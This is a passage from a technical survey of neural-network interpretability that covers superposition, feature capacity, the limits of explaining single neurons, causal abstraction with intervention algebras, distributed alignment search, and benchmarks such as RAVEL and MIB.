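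Someone who looks only at neuron 1 cannot tell what caused its activation. A value of 0.31 could come from feature 2, feature 5, or a weak feature 1, and a value of −0.50 fits four different pairs of features. If each feature is either absent or at full strength, there are 32 possible combinations, but neuron 1 takes only 17 different values across them. The two neurons together distinguish more combinations than either does alone. The only two they cannot tell apart are all five features at once and no features, because the five directions add up to zero.

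When features vary in strength, even the activations of both neurons together are ambiguous. Features 1 and 3 at full strength add up to activations of (0.19, 0.59), and feature 2 alone at 62% strength produces the same two numbers. Given features 1 and 3, the decoder described above would report feature 2 instead, and no decoder could do better without information about which explanation is more likely. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. If red, green and blue have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, a dark red and a medium salmon are represented by the same point. Allowing at most two of the three colours at once removes the ambiguity, but then the layer can no longer represent salmon or white. A decoder that assumes sparse inputs fails on inputs that aren't sparse.

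### How much of a dimension each feature gets

*Toy Models of Superposition* and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* use the same formula to divide a layer's dimensions among its features. The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is its direction and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, and overlap lowers it. The capacities in a layer never add up to more than its number of dimensions.

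In the pentagon, the squared dot products of feature 1 with the five directions are 1, 0.095, 0.655, 0.655 and 0.095. They add up to 2.5, so the capacity of feature 1 is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4. By symmetry, the other four features have the same capacity, so the total is 2 and the features use both of the layer's dimensions fully.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity* notes that a feature's capacity also equals the squared correlation between the feature and the value read along its direction. If the five features are uncorrelated and vary equally, that reading explains 40% of the variance of each. No other linear reading does better on average, because, as Shi and colleagues show, a linear decoder of five such features in two dimensions leaves at least 60% of their total variance unexplained. Each feature of the opposite pair in one neuron has a capacity of 1/2, which matches the linear limit derived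 earlier. A nonlinear decoder can do much better, so a low capacity doesn't mean that the network has lost the feature.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity* also works out which features should share dimensions. It studies a network whose hidden neurons square their inputs, where increasing a feature's capacity reduces the loss by a calculable amount. The best allocation adds capacity wherever it reduces the loss most, until a further increase would reduce the loss equally for all features that share. Features above a cutoff in importance each get a full dimension, the least important get no capacity, and those in between share dimensions.

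Whether any features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature divided by its squared variance. Kurtosis is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. If the kurtosis k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions. Above 3, features share dimensions if their importance is between 2 ÷ (k − 1) times the cutoff and the cutoff. For example, k is 20 for a feature that is zero 95% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be a fixed positive or negative value, so the range starts at about a tenth of the cutoff. The most important features would therefore each have their own direction, and possibly their own neuron, while many less important features overlap. If this carries over to real networks, successfully explaining a few conspicuous neurons is little evidence that the rest can be explained.

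### The case against explaining neurons one at a time

Some of the difficulty of explaining neurons would remain without superposition, though people often cite it as the reason.

A neuron that represents several unrelated features has no short, accurate description. In the pentagon, neuron 1 might be labelled "feature 1" because feature 1 activates it most, but that label leaves out features 3 and 4, which lower its activation almost as strongly as feature 1 raises it. The layer with the 20-degree rotation has the same problem, even though it has no superposition.

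Ablation, which means setting a neuron to zero to see what the network loses, has a similar problem. In the 20-degree layer, feature 2 alone produces the activations 0.34 and 0.94. If we set the first neuron to zero and undo the rotation, we get 0.88 for feature 2 instead of 1, and −0.32 for feature 1, which is absent. The ablation changed both values, so its effect on the output doesn't reveal the role of either feature. In the pentagon, ablation can even make a different feature appear. If only feature 3 is present and we set neuron 1 to zero, the activations become 0 and 0.59. After the bias and the ReLU, we get 0.04 for feature 3 and 0.25 for feature 2. An experimenter could conclude that neuron 1 suppresses feature 2, when it was helping to represent feature 3.

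Explaining each neuron separately and then combining the explanations doesn't work either, and again a rotation is enough to cause the problem. In the 20-degree layer, neither neuron's activation is a partial detection of feature 1, because each also varies with feature 2, and only a combination of the two neurons cancels out feature 2's effect.

If the features were only rotated relative to the neurons, switching to a better set of axes would remove all three difficulties, but under superposition they persist in every set of axes. Even a reading along the correct direction for a feature includes contributions from other features, and changing the activations along that direction changes the readings for those features too. Ivanov and colleagues connect this to the problem that researchers who steer a model by pushing its activations along one concept's direction often shift other concepts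 by accident.

| Claim | Is a rotation enough? | What superposition adds |
|---|---|---|
| No short description fits a neuron | Yes | Some neurons stay mixed in any set of axes |
| Ablating a neuron disturbs several features | Yes | So does changing the activations along a feature's own direction |
| Features appear only in combinations of neurons | Yes | Linear combinations still contain interference |
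| No change of axes solves these problems | No | This claim depends on it |

The problem also affects the connections between features. Two features can appear to be connected only because their directions overlap, even though the connection does nothing useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections interference weights and regard them as a central obstacle to explaining a model in general rather than on one example.

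A neuron's highest activations can still identify a single feature. If features appear one at a time and never exceed full strength, only feature 1 can push neuron 1 above 0.31. So a label based on a neuron's highest activations may be correct for that range and wrong below it. The five numbers in the table above describe the neuron exactly, but we can list them only if we already know the five features, and in a real network we would be studying the neuron to help find those features.

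### Testing explanations of real neurons

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) took several collections of text and examined the sentences in each that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. A neuron could seem to encode one simple concept in one collection and a different one in another. They attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each collection covering only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

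The pentagon shows how this could happen. If feature 1 never occurred in a collection of inputs, those that most activate neuron 1 would contain features 2 and 5, and a researcher would name the neuron after those features. Adding inputs with feature 1 would change the name without changing the network. Shi and colleagues report that Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that the top sentences for randomly chosen directions form coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. So a convincing set of top examples is weak evidence that a neuron, or any other direction, has a special role.

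Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced human judgement with a prediction test. They showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activations and asked for a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. They applied this test to all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of a percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

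We would expect a low success rate if most neurons mix features, but it could also be low because GPT-4 is weak at writing or applying explanations. A high score is also ambiguous, because an explanation that predicts when a neuron is active may not describe what the network uses the neuron for.

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested these same explanations in two ways. The observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept in its explanation and on no others. The other test intervenes on the neuron to check whether it mediates the concept's effect on the model's output. Even the highest-scoring explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. The lack of causal effect is the more damaging result, but superposition isn't its only possible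 cause. If a network stores a concept redundantly across many neurons, intervening on one of them will do little even when its explanation is correct.

Later work has mostly moved from neurons to directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) asked the language model Claude 3 Opus to rate from 0 to 3 how well a direction's description matched the text that activated it. These ratings check whether the concept is present when the direction is active, but not whether the direction is active whenever the concept is present, which Huang and colleagues required of neurons.

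Neurons may still be useful units of analysis. Barez and colleagues note recent findings that the wide hidden layers inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks yield more interpretable representations without added decomposition. These layers have many more neurons than there are dimensions in the vectors they read from and write to, so features may not need to share neurons as much.

### How wide a layer must be

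Even if single neurons are unreliable, a decoder may still be able to recover every feature from the layer as a whole. How many features the layer can hold in this way depends mainly on the decoder and on k, the number of features active at once.

Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues (2026) on the width needed for a single linear map to read every feature to within a fixed error, on every input with at most k active features. This width grows almost as fast as the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features d. A linear decoder can therefore read from a very large set of possible features as long as few are active together. The lower bound holds for any choice of directions, but it assumes that k is no larger than about the logarithm of d.

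A decoder can also solve a small optimisation problem for each input, looking for the sparsest list of features that would produce the activations. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that this needs a width that grows like k × log(d/k), where k is the number of active features and d is the total number of features. Doubling k roughly doubles the width this method needs, whereas a linear map needs about four times the width.

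The toy models' decoder, a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU, lies in between. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study when it gives a positive reading for exactly the features that are present, treating each feature as either present or absent. If the features appear at random and the directions are well spread out, the decoder almost always succeeds with up to about m ÷ log(d) active features in a layer of m neurons. To guarantee success on every combination of features, they have to limit the number of active features to about the square root of m.

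| Decoder | What it recovers | Width, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every feature's value to a fixed error, on all inputs with k active features | About k² × log d, with a nearly matching lower bound |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | Which features are present, on almost all random inputs | About k × log d is enough |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | Which features are present, on all inputs with k active features | About k² is enough for the best-spread directions |
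| Sparse optimisation | Every feature's exact value, on all inputs with k active features | About k × log(d/k) is enough |

These results assume that someone chose suitable directions and that the decoder knows them, and neither is guaranteed in a trained network. The results also change how we should interpret a failed linear probe. Shi and colleagues point out that a low score may only mean that the probe is the wrong kind of decoder. In the example of two features in one neuron, a linear probe never scores above 1/2.

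### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, and this takes a wider network than storage alone. Adler and Shavit (2024) compare the two for simple logical tasks. If a small, fixed number of d′ features are active at once, the width needed to store which ones are active grows only with log d′. For computation, they consider a network design that must be able to produce any ordered list of d′ outputs, each indicating whether a particular pair of inputs is active together.

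The lower bound comes from counting. There are d′! ways to order the list, so it takes about d′ × log d′ bits to specify one, and the weights must store those bits. If each weight holds a few bits and the network has a fixed number of layers with m² weights each, the width m must be at least about √(d′ × log d′). For a million outputs, log₂ d′ is about 20, so the bound is about 4,500, ignoring constants. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network whose width is close to this bound when at most two inputs are active.

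The bound applies to a design that can handle every ordering, and one particular computation may need much less. Hänni and colleagues (2024) fixed the task as computing, for every pair of inputs, whether both are present. They built a layer whose width grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, or about the fourth root of the number of outputs. In the simplest version, each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it becomes active when at least two of its inputs are present. Averaging over all the neurons connected to both input 3 and input 8 shows whether those two inputs are both present. Each result is therefore spread over many neurons, which also contribute to many other results. Describing one neuron as "active when two or more of these inputs are present" would be accurate but would not identify any of the results that the layer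 computes.

These networks are theoretical constructions, and training may not produce anything similar. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network beat a baseline that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) later showed that the task contained an unintended linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without it.

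Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and found that training with squared error produced a network that served half the features and dropped the rest. Penalising the fourth power of the error instead gave large errors so much more weight that the network served all 100. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. They then copied one feature's pattern of activations onto the neurons of another feature, and in every pair they tested, the second feature became the strongest output. This is good evidence that the pattern across shared neurons determines the output in that network. The squared-error result also shows that training doesn't always lead features to share neurons.

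### Is superposition real in large models?

Superposition certainly occurs in the toy models, because the experimenters chose the features and can inspect W. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks. They suspected that the neat geometry, which seemed "too elegant to be true", was at least partly specific to their model. Their main experiments used independent features, whereas real features are often correlated. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

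Polysemantic neurons are the most familiar evidence of superposition, but they are weak evidence because rotation and chance can also produce them. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million units on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. About 65% of the units were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves roughly 12 million. Anthropic did not publish the layer's width, but it is surely much smaller than 12 million. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token, so the sparsity that superposition needs seems to be present. But the count alone cannot confirm the superposition hypothesis, because the researchers chose the number of units and adopted superposition as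 a working assumption. Barez and colleagues add that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

Some studies test consequences of superposition instead. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that interference should make a model's loss fall in proportion to 1/m as its width m grows. In open language models they found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, fairly close to the predicted 1. However, Shi and colleagues note that the analysis counts every vocabulary item as a feature and examines only the final part of the model, which turns activations into word predictions. It does not measure the intermediate layers, where most interpretability work takes place.

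Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that make a network give the wrong answer. In their synthetic networks, the successful attacks exploited overlapping directions. When the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own direction, perpendicular to the others, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. For image classifiers, they found only correlations between attacks and overlap.

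The evidence makes superposition plausible, as does the fact that a language model presumably distinguishes more people, places and topics than a layer has dimensions. To show directly that a layer meets the definition, researchers would need to specify more features than the layer has dimensions, show that the network uses them, and read all of them back with one decoder to a stated tolerance. Researchers can do this in toy models because they specify the features in advance. For a large model they have no such list, and have to estimate the features from the same activations in which the features are supposed to be superposed.

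## Modular features as variables that can be set separately

Without a list of a large model's features, a definition has to start from operations an experimenter can perform on the network. Geiger and colleagues start from the operation of setting a quantity to a chosen value and leaving everything else alone.

This is difficult when a quantity is spread over several neurons. Suppose that a network computes two quantities, a and b, and that a layer of two neurons stores their sum and their difference:

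neuron 1 = a + b

neuron 2 = a − b

If a is 3 and b is 1, neuron 1 has activation 4 (the sum) and neuron 2 has activation 2 (the difference). Suppose we want to know what the network would do if a were 5 and b were still 1. If we change only neuron 1, setting it to the new sum of 6, the activations are 6 and 2. These correspond to a = 4 and b = 2, so we have changed both quantities. Setting the neurons to 6 and 4 works on this input. But on an input where b is 2, the right activations would be 7 and 3, and setting the neurons to 6 and 4 would reset b to 1. So no fixed pair of activations can set a to 5 and leave b unchanged on every input.

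Earlier theories of causal abstraction had the same difficulty. They let a high-level variable correspond to a group of neurons, but two variables could not share a neuron, and here a and b must each correspond to both neurons.

### Three kinds of intervention

Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem with a more general kind of intervention. They illustrate it on a model with two variables, where X is a whole number from 0 to 9 and Y is true if X is greater than 5.

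A hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. It might hold Y at "true" whatever X is.

A soft intervention replaces a mechanism with another function, such as "Y is true if X is at most 5". In this example, Y still depends on X.

An interventional maps old mechanisms to new ones. For example, "negate the output of Y's mechanism" turns the mechanism "X is greater than 5" into "X is at most 5".

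In this model the soft intervention and the interventional have the same result, but they would differ if we started from a different mechanism. If Y were true for even numbers, the soft intervention would still produce "X is at most 5", while the interventional would produce "X is odd". Repeating the soft intervention has no further effect, whereas applying the interventional twice restores the original model because the second negation undoes the first.

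An interventional can set a in the two-neuron layer. It lets the existing mechanisms compute the activations, then recovers a as half their sum and b as half their difference. It replaces a with 5 and sets the two activations to the new values of a + b and a − b. The activations become 6 and 4 when b is 1, and 7 and 3 when b is 2.

A soft intervention could set a to 5 once, by giving the neurons the formulas 5 + b and 5 − b, with b computed from the input. Geiger and colleagues called such a change a soft intervention in their 2023 paper on finding alignments. But a second soft intervention that sets b to 0 replaces both formulas with a, as computed from the input, so the 5 is lost. An interventional that sets b to 0 modifies the mechanisms already in place, so a remains 5.

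### The two laws

Interventionals include every way of turning one model into another with the same variables, and most of them are very different from setting a variable. One of Geiger and colleagues' examples makes X equal to 6 when Y is true and 0 when Y is false, and also negates Y's mechanism. The resulting model has no consistent state, because if Y is true, X is 6, which makes Y false, and if Y is false, X is 0, which makes Y true. Applying the same interventional again produces a model with two consistent states.

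To exclude such cases, they look for sets of operations that obey two laws:

- When two operations set different variables, their order makes no difference.
- When two operations set the same variable, the last one cancels the first.

Assigning values to variables in a computer program follows both rules. "x = 3" and "y = 7" can run in either order, and running "x = 8" after "x = 3" leaves x at 8. A set of operations that combine in this way is an intervention algebra. Hard interventions form an intervention algebra, and so do soft interventions, because both kinds discard the old mechanism.

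Flipping a bit breaks the second law. If X is 0 or 1, replacing X with 1 − X twice restores the original value, but the law requires the same result as flipping once. Steering a language model by adding a fixed vector to its activations also breaks the law, because adding the vector twice moves the activations twice as far as adding it once.

Fixing a digit of an integer obeys both laws. Count the digits from the right, starting at 0. To make digit p equal to q, we subtract the old digit and add the new one at the same place:

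new number = old number − (old digit × 10ᵖ) + (q × 10ᵖ)

Setting the tens digit of 472 to 5 gives 472 − 70 + 50 = 452. If we also set the units digit to 9, we get 459 whichever digit we set first. Setting the tens digit of 472 to 5 and then to 8 gives 482, the same as setting it directly to 8. The model has only one variable, the integer, but each digit of the integer behaves like a variable with ten possible values.

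A representation theorem generalizes this to any collection of operations that are sorted into groups and combined using only the two laws: operations from different groups commute, and each operation overrides earlier ones from its own group. The combined operations always have the structure of hard interventions on some set of variables, with one variable for each group and one value for each operation in that group.

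The proof reduces every sequence of operations to a standard form. For example, in "tens to 5, units to 9, tens to 8", we delete the first step, because a later step overrides it, and put the remaining two in a fixed order. The result is a hard intervention, which is a list of variables with one value each.

### Changing the variables without losing anything

The digits and the quantities a and b are not among the variables that the models started with. A bijective translation is a reversible rule, τ, that converts every complete setting of the old variables into a setting of new ones. It also determines the new mechanisms:

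F\*(v\*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v\*)))

Here F stands for the old mechanisms, F\* for the new ones, and v\* for a setting of the new variables. The formula converts the new values into old ones, runs the old mechanisms on them, and converts the result into new values.

In the two-neuron layer, τ turns the activations into a and b. If a later neuron adds neuron 1 to twice neuron 2, its translated mechanism is (a + b) + 2(a − b), or 3a − b. Describing a computer by its assembly code instead of its individual bits of memory is a different kind of redescription, because nobody could recover the omitted detail from the code.

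Geiger and colleagues prove that every hard intervention on the new variables corresponds to an interventional on the old ones. The interventional for a is the procedure above, which recovers a and b, replaces a and converts back. Intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening, so the interventionals inherit the two laws from the hard interventions.

Modular features are defined as any set of variables that form an intervention algebra and are accessible through a bijective translation. Many units that researchers already study meet this definition.

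| Candidate | Translation | What can be set separately |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | None needed | Each activation |
| Perpendicular directions | A rotation | The value along each direction |
| Attention heads | Grouping the numbers in each head's output | Each head's output |
| Principal components | A rotation computed from a sample of activations | The value along each component |
| Probe subspace | A rotation that puts the directions the probe reads first | The part the probe reads, and the rest |

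Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. A layer has several heads, and their outputs can be set separately before the network adds them together, since the sum alone does not determine them. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A linear probe divides the layer into two parts, the few directions it reads and all the directions perpendicular to those, which it ignores.

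Perpendicular directions are convenient because changing the value along one doesn't change the values along the others. Suppose instead that we read a layer along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and change each reading by moving the activations along its own direction. If we start from (0, 0) and set the first reading to 1 and then the second to 0, the activations end at (0.64, −0.48). If we set them in the opposite order, the activations end at (1, 0), so the first law fails. We can fix this by changing each reading in a way that holds the other fixed. Both orders then lead to (1, −0.75), where the readings are 1 and 0. Two overlapping directions can therefore be modular features, as long as the intervention corrects for the overlap. With more directions than neurons, no such correction can hold all the other readings fixed.

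An experimenter can set two modular features separately even when they strongly influence each other. For example, a neuron in the first layer affects neurons in the second, but an experimenter can still set either one.

### Learning the rotation

A layer of neurons has infinitely many rotations, and the definition does not specify which one to use. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in the 2023 paper. DAS uses a high-level algorithm to find a suitable rotation.

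1. The experimenter freezes the trained network and chooses a high-level algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. A matrix R rotates the layer's activations into new coordinates. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own block of coordinates. R must stay orthogonal, which means that the new axes remain perpendicular and R is exactly reversible.
3. The network runs on a base input and on a source input for each variable. In the rotated coordinates, each variable's block in the base run takes its values from the corresponding source run.
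4. The inverse of R converts the result back into activations, and the remaining layers run as usual.
5. The algorithm makes the same swaps and supplies the output that the network should now give. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to that output. It is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1.
6. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss, and the process repeats with other inputs.

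In the layer that stores the sum and difference of a and b, the base input with a = 3 and b = 1 has activations (4, 2), and the source input with a = 5 and b = 2 has activations (7, 3). If R leaves the activations unchanged, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (7, 2), which corresponds to a = 4.5 and b = 2.5. If R rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the first coordinate depends only on a, so swapping it and rotating back gives (6, 4), the correct activations for a = 5 and b = 1. The loss is lower for rotations that make the later layers respond as if only a had changed.

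DAS keeps the network's weights fixed during the search, so it can only find directions that already have the required effect and cannot train the network to do the task.

### Finding the equality relations

In the hierarchical equality experiment, the algorithm that computes both pair relations fitted the network best. Its accuracy depends on the layer and on how many dimensions each relation gets.

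| Alignment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated, 1 of 16 dimensions per relation | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Rotated, 2 of 16 dimensions per relation | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Rotated, 8 of 16 dimensions per relation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Rotated, 16 of 32 dimensions per relation | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Best neuron-aligned groups found by search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neuron-aligned version closest to the rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

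Two dimensions per relation are almost enough in the first layer. In the third layer, no alignment does much better than chance, probably because the network has already combined the two relations into an answer.

The scores for the rotations are slightly too high, because they come from the training data and are the best of three runs. But they can also be too low. With 8 of 16 dimensions per relation, DAS scored 1.00 for both relations together but only 0.90 in a separate search for the first relation alone. The rotation that separates both relations should also work for one of them, so the separate search probably failed to find it. A low DAS score is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent.

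Even with a high score, the directions for the first relation might store the two objects themselves, and later layers might compare them. To check, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace they had found for that relation, looking for a part that encoded the identity of the first object. It scored between 0.50 and 0.51, so the network appears to store the relation without the objects.

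The same check gave a different result in a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences in each example differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. In the model's ninth layer, DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace that scored 1.00 for a variable representing whether one word implies the other. But a second rotation inside that subspace found a part that encoded the identity of a word, with an accuracy of 0.98. The subspace apparently held both words, from which later layers could work out the relation. Replacing both words with those from another example also replaces the relation, so the subspace could score perfectly even if it stored the words rather than the relation.

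The 2023 paper also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, whose accuracy on the equality task was 50%. The search could not raise the interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. Geiger and colleagues take this experiment as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. Because the search can raise interchange intervention accuracy in a wide enough layer even when the network has not learned the task, high scores in wide layers need to be compared with those from a random network.

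### Separating the facts about a city

The equality task has two clearly defined variables, but knowledge in a language model is less clearly divided. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark to test whether interpretability methods can separate it. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

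One test uses the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". The experimenter takes the supposed continent feature from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" and puts it into the run on Paris, at the last token of the city's name. The model should now answer "Asia". After the same swap, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

The Cause score is the percentage of trials in which the target attribute changes to the source's value. The Iso score is the percentage in which the other attributes keep their original values. The final score is the average of the two. On prompts that the model answers correctly, an intervention that did nothing would score about 0% for Cause and 100% for Iso, and one that replaced every fact about Paris would score the reverse. Both would average about 50%, so a method has to score well above that to show that it has separated the attributes.

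Huang and colleagues compared methods on Llama 2 7B, an open language model, and reported each method's score at its best layer. They tested each method on cities and other entities that were new to it, and separately on new wordings.

| What the intervention swaps | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Selected principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
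| Directions found by an adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neurons chosen by a learned mask | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Subspace found by DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Subspace found by multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS optimises only the Cause score. Multi-task DAS, which the paper introduced, also penalises changes to other attributes. Its improvement over DAS shows that a subspace can have the intended effect while also affecting other facts. Even the best method leaves much of the knowledge entangled, but the country feature becomes better isolated in later layers, with its Iso score rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

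No supervised method could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, though language and continent could be separated. This may be because the model stores country and language in the same directions. It may instead store them separately but use the country to work out the language, in which case changing the country should change the language too. Modular features can influence each other, so a method that finds the right ones can still get a low Iso score.

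Later work changed either the methods under test or where they intervene. *SAEBench* (2025) adapts the benchmark to sparse autoencoders by learning which of their units to transfer from Tokyo to Paris. *HyperDAS* (2025) automates the choice of where in the text and the model to intervene, using a separate network to generate the settings for DAS. According to the paper, the usual choice, the last token of the entity's name, is not right for every entity.

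*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that tests methods on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, with a private test set for submissions. DAS was the best method for locating causal variables, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. As in *RAVEL*, DAS has an advantage because it trains on counterfactual outputs, which the benchmark also scores. The result is good evidence that this kind of supervision helps, but it doesn't show that the unsupervised features describe the network incorrectly.

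The benchmark also became the basis of a public competition. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), each submission had to include a translation into new features, its inverse, and a list of the coordinates that encode the variable. This is close to a standard format for describing modular features. One method in the results extends DAS with a small nonlinear network, so it doesn't assume that a rotation is enough.

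### Whether separability makes a feature meaningful

The definition of a modular feature is easy to satisfy. Every bijective translation produces variables that an experimenter can set separately, so even a random rotation turns a layer into modular features.

The two laws allow more than one set of variables for the same layer. Suppose a layer stores two truth values for a city, one for "it is in France" and one for "its people speak French". We can redescribe it with "it is in France" and "the two truth values match". This translation is reversible, because the first truth value and the match together determine the second. The variables in both descriptions obey the laws, but the descriptions differ on what it means to change the country and leave everything else alone. For Tokyo, both of the original truth values are false, so they match. Under the original description, setting "it is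 in France" to true leaves the language unchanged. Under the new one, the same change leaves the match unchanged, so "its people speak French" also becomes true.

The principal components in *RAVEL* make the same point with a real model. An experimenter can set each component without disturbing the others, but swapping the ones that best predicted an attribute separated it no better than replacing the whole vector. (The components might do better with another way of selecting them, because a component that predicts an attribute need not be one that the model uses.)

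Geiger and colleagues treat the usefulness of a particular set of modular features as an empirical hypothesis that an experiment can refute, and do not claim that such features are meaningful by definition. The features "it is in France" and "its people speak French" are favoured over the alternative if a high-level algorithm that uses them as variables correctly predicts the effects of swapping them. This test provides little evidence if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated.

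Modularity makes it clear what intervening on a feature would be, while the feature's meaning has to come from the match with an algorithm. That division is reasonable, but it departs from ordinary usage, because researchers who say they have found a feature usually mean more than that a layer has a coordinate system.

### Rival definitions

Three other definitions put more of the meaning into the word "feature" itself, and they conflict even in quite simple cases. One defines a feature as a property of the input that people can understand, such as a curve or the language of a text. Another, which follows from the linear representation hypothesis, defines it as a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) proposes that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

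| Case | Understandable property | Direction | Own neuron in a larger network | Modular feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinate from a random rotation | Usually not | Yes, if any direction counts | Probably not | Yes |
| The tens digit of a number stored in one neuron | Yes | No | Depends on the task | Yes |
| One of five overlapping directions in two neurons | If people can name it | Yes | Probably | Not through a rotation |

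Requiring that people understand a feature rules out the random coordinate. It also rules out anything a network uses that people have no concept for, and it makes the list of features depend on the observer. Geiger and colleagues' framework instead places the understandable concepts in the high-level algorithm, so a network can have a modular feature that nobody has named yet.

The definition by directions does not fit the digit example well. A neuron that stores a number from 0 to 999 has only one direction, but we can set each of the number's three digits separately, and no multiple of the activation equals the tens digit. Real networks may store information in such ways. Geiger and colleagues cite the "onion" representations that Csordás and colleagues found in simple recurrent networks in 2024, whose features are not linearly accessible. They therefore consider the linear representation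 hypothesis too restrictive to build into a definition. If the hypothesis is true, rotations will be sufficient translations anyway. But the definition by directions easily handles five features in two neurons, which a reversible linear map cannot do. Superposition makes this case important.

Defining features by reference to larger networks avoids both human judgement and a commitment to directions. It also explains why a mixture of two topics isn't a feature, since a network with neurons to spare would presumably give each topic its own neuron. But it makes a claim about the network under study depend on another network, which may not exist. Training a larger network wouldn't settle whether a property is a feature, because that network might solve the task differently, and Lecomte and colleagues found that features can share a neuron by accident even when there are more than enough neurons.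 A researcher who found no separate neuron for a property could always say that the network was still too small.

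## When features outnumber dimensions: sparse dictionaries and their costs

Superposition is the hardest case for a definition that requires an experimenter to be able to set features separately. Three features in a layer of two neurons are enough to show the difficulty. Let their directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

We read these features much as we did for the pentagon. If only feature 1 is active, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the decoder recovers the feature exactly at any strength, as Shi and colleagues point out.

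### Setting three features in a plane

Setting the features is harder. The calculation that follows is original, not an example taken from Geiger and colleagues or another paper. To set feature i to a value a, we move the activations h along wᵢ until the reading, wᵢ · h, equals a:

new h = h + (a − wᵢ · h) × wᵢ

Suppose both activations start at zero and we set features 1 and 2 to 1.

| Order | After the first step | After the second step | Final readings of features 1, 2 and 3 |
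|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, then feature 2 | (1, 0) | (0.25, 1.30) | 0.25, 1, −1.25 |
| Feature 2, then feature 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (1, 0.87) | 1, 0.25, −1.25 |

The order matters, so the first law fails, just as it did for two overlapping directions in the previous section.

The earlier correction, which changes each reading while holding the other fixed, repairs this for any two of the features. Editing features 1 and 2 in either order now ends at (1, 1.73), where both of their readings are 1. But the reading for feature 3 is then −2. The three directions add up to zero, so the three readings always do too, and setting two of them determines the third. An experimenter can therefore treat any two of the features as variables, but not all three.

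We can't set the three features separately, even if we distinguish each feature from its linear reading. If features are never negative and at most two are active at once, each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one setting of the three features, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues showed with colours, so the translation is reversible. But if features 1 and 2 are at full strength, adding feature 3 at full strength brings the activations to (0, 0), which decodes to no active features. Geiger and colleagues' definition requires a bijective translation to cover every combination of values of the new variables, and here the combinations with three active features are missing.

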